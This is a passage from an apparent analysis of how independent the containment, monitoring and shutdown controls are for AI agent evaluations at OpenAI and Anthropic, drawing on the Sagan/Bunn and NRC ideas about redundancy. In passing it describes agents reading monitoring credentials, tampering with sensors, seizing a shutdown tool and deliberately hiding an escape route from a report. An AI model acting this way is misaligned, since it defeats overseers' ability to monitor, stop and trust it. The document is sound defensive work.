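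Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated Sagan's three effects and found support for two. Shared errors could make additional guards counterproductive, and shirking both wasted effort and worsened those errors. The simulation used Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows that they could produce this result but not how often they do. Sagan later said in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017) that his exchange with Bunn made them both realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

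Bunn's answer seems right for containment, because a company can run such tests cheaply. It could plant harmful changes among ordinary ones and count how many get past one reviewer and how many get past two. Sagan's argument also applies more to adding safeguards than to separating existing ones, since splitting the deployment account, for example, doesn't create a new program with access to every secret.

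Splitting does create more sets of rules to maintain, and therefore more mistakes. Suppose a single repository contains a change that opens its layers 1 time in 10,000. If the company splits it in two, each half goes wrong twice as often because fewer people review it. Splitting it into four doubles the rate again. If the mistakes are independent, the results are:

| Repositories | At least one is wrong | All are wrong |
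|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | About 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 25 million |
| 4 | About 1 in 625 | 1 in 39 trillion |

The first split quadruples the rate of mistakes but makes a joint failure 2,500 times rarer. The second adds many more mistakes for almost no benefit. A shared identity system would limit the benefit further, as it does with separate administrator accounts. These rates are invented, but one well-chosen split will often be enough.

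New enforcement points may also need custom software, like the egress proxy that failed at Anthropic. Where possible, a company should build the extra layer from established parts and configure it separately. Anthropic also recommends treating an approved domain as permission to use every function available there. That view would have drawn attention to the file uploads that its proxy let through.

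Stronger isolation can also hide an agent from the people monitoring it. Companies found this when their endpoint security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. A sensor inside the machine would record more of what the agent does than one outside, but it would be easier for the agent to reach, and an agent with full administrator rights could tamper with it. Anthropic advises developers to plan for this problem early.

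### Shared parts that the remedies create

Some remedies replace one shared cause with another. OpenAI is setting up common baseline monitoring for accounts, networks and control planes across its research environments. This should help staff connect warnings they previously handled separately. But a gap in the common rules could hide an attack in every environment, and the agents had already read credentials for OpenAI's monitoring sensors in July. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automatic tests of its controls. These would give more independent protection if their alerts didn't pass through the same monitoring system.

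OpenAI is also developing a company-wide tool to stop evaluations by type of workload, agent or task, and a way to end them automatically if staff don't answer an alert. A single tool is faster than finding each run by hand. But if it fails, or agents gain control of it, every run may continue. A partial failure could be worse if the tool reports success. The NRC warns that operators may take longer to correct an emergency cooling system that starts only partly but reports success than one that doesn't start at all. A shutdown tool that stopped half the agents but reported that all had stopped would mislead staff in the same way.

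Alternatively, the company could give each run a permission that expires every few minutes unless a separate system renews it. If the renewal system failed, the agents would stop instead of continuing to run. The NRC mentions a similar device, a watchdog timer that puts equipment in a safe state without relying on the main system's software. Ghanem argues that the power to stop a group of models has to come from outside them, because an attacker who corrupts the models also corrupts every check that runs on them. The drawback is that a fault in the renewal system would stop all the company's research runs at once.

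OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models to look for weaknesses in their containment. This helps because a model's attempts to escape give some indication of what the same model could do during an evaluation. They are less informative about what a later model could find, and a model could deliberately leave an escape route out of its report to keep it available.

There is more reason for concern if the same family of models also writes or reviews the infrastructure code. Anthropic already uses automated review for changes to that code. Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap with a ratio:

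ρ = miss rate on the builder's own flaws / miss rate on flaws planted independently.

If a model misses 30% of the flaws in code written by its own family but only 15% of planted flaws, the ratio of the two rates, ρ, is 2. A ρ of 1 would indicate independence. When ρ is 2, multiplying the two models' error rates predicts only half the flaws that get through. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has directly measured whether models from one family fail together when they build, defend and test a system. Until someone does, conventional scanners and human testers are a sensible supplement.

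### What current requirements say about independence

According to Ghanem, IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial kinds. He objects that two organisations could meet all three conditions and still share blind spots because they use the same model. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems and intervene or stop them. A person who can stop the system is a useful control outside the software, but having one doesn't show whether the system's sandbox and firewall have the same administrator.

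Anthropic's practices of August 2026 apply to outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. By default, evaluators should use a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's interface, and keep the keys for that interface outside the sandbox. When they have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, that test should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should confirm that each task is solvable, since agents often look for other routes when it isn't. During the evaluation, a monitor given the permitted scope should alert a person and end the run if the model goes beyond that scope.

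These are good practices, but they don't require separate administrators, credentials or configuration sources. An evaluator could apparently follow all of them with one engineer and one configuration file. OpenAI's plan calls for independent controls but gives no criteria for judging whether they are independent.

The NRC's conditions would be a useful addition to both. An evaluator could document which tools, machines and accounts can change each control, and explain why no single tool, machine or account can open every control. This might take a few days for a small test environment, but the document would need continual updating for a large research cluster that changes every week.
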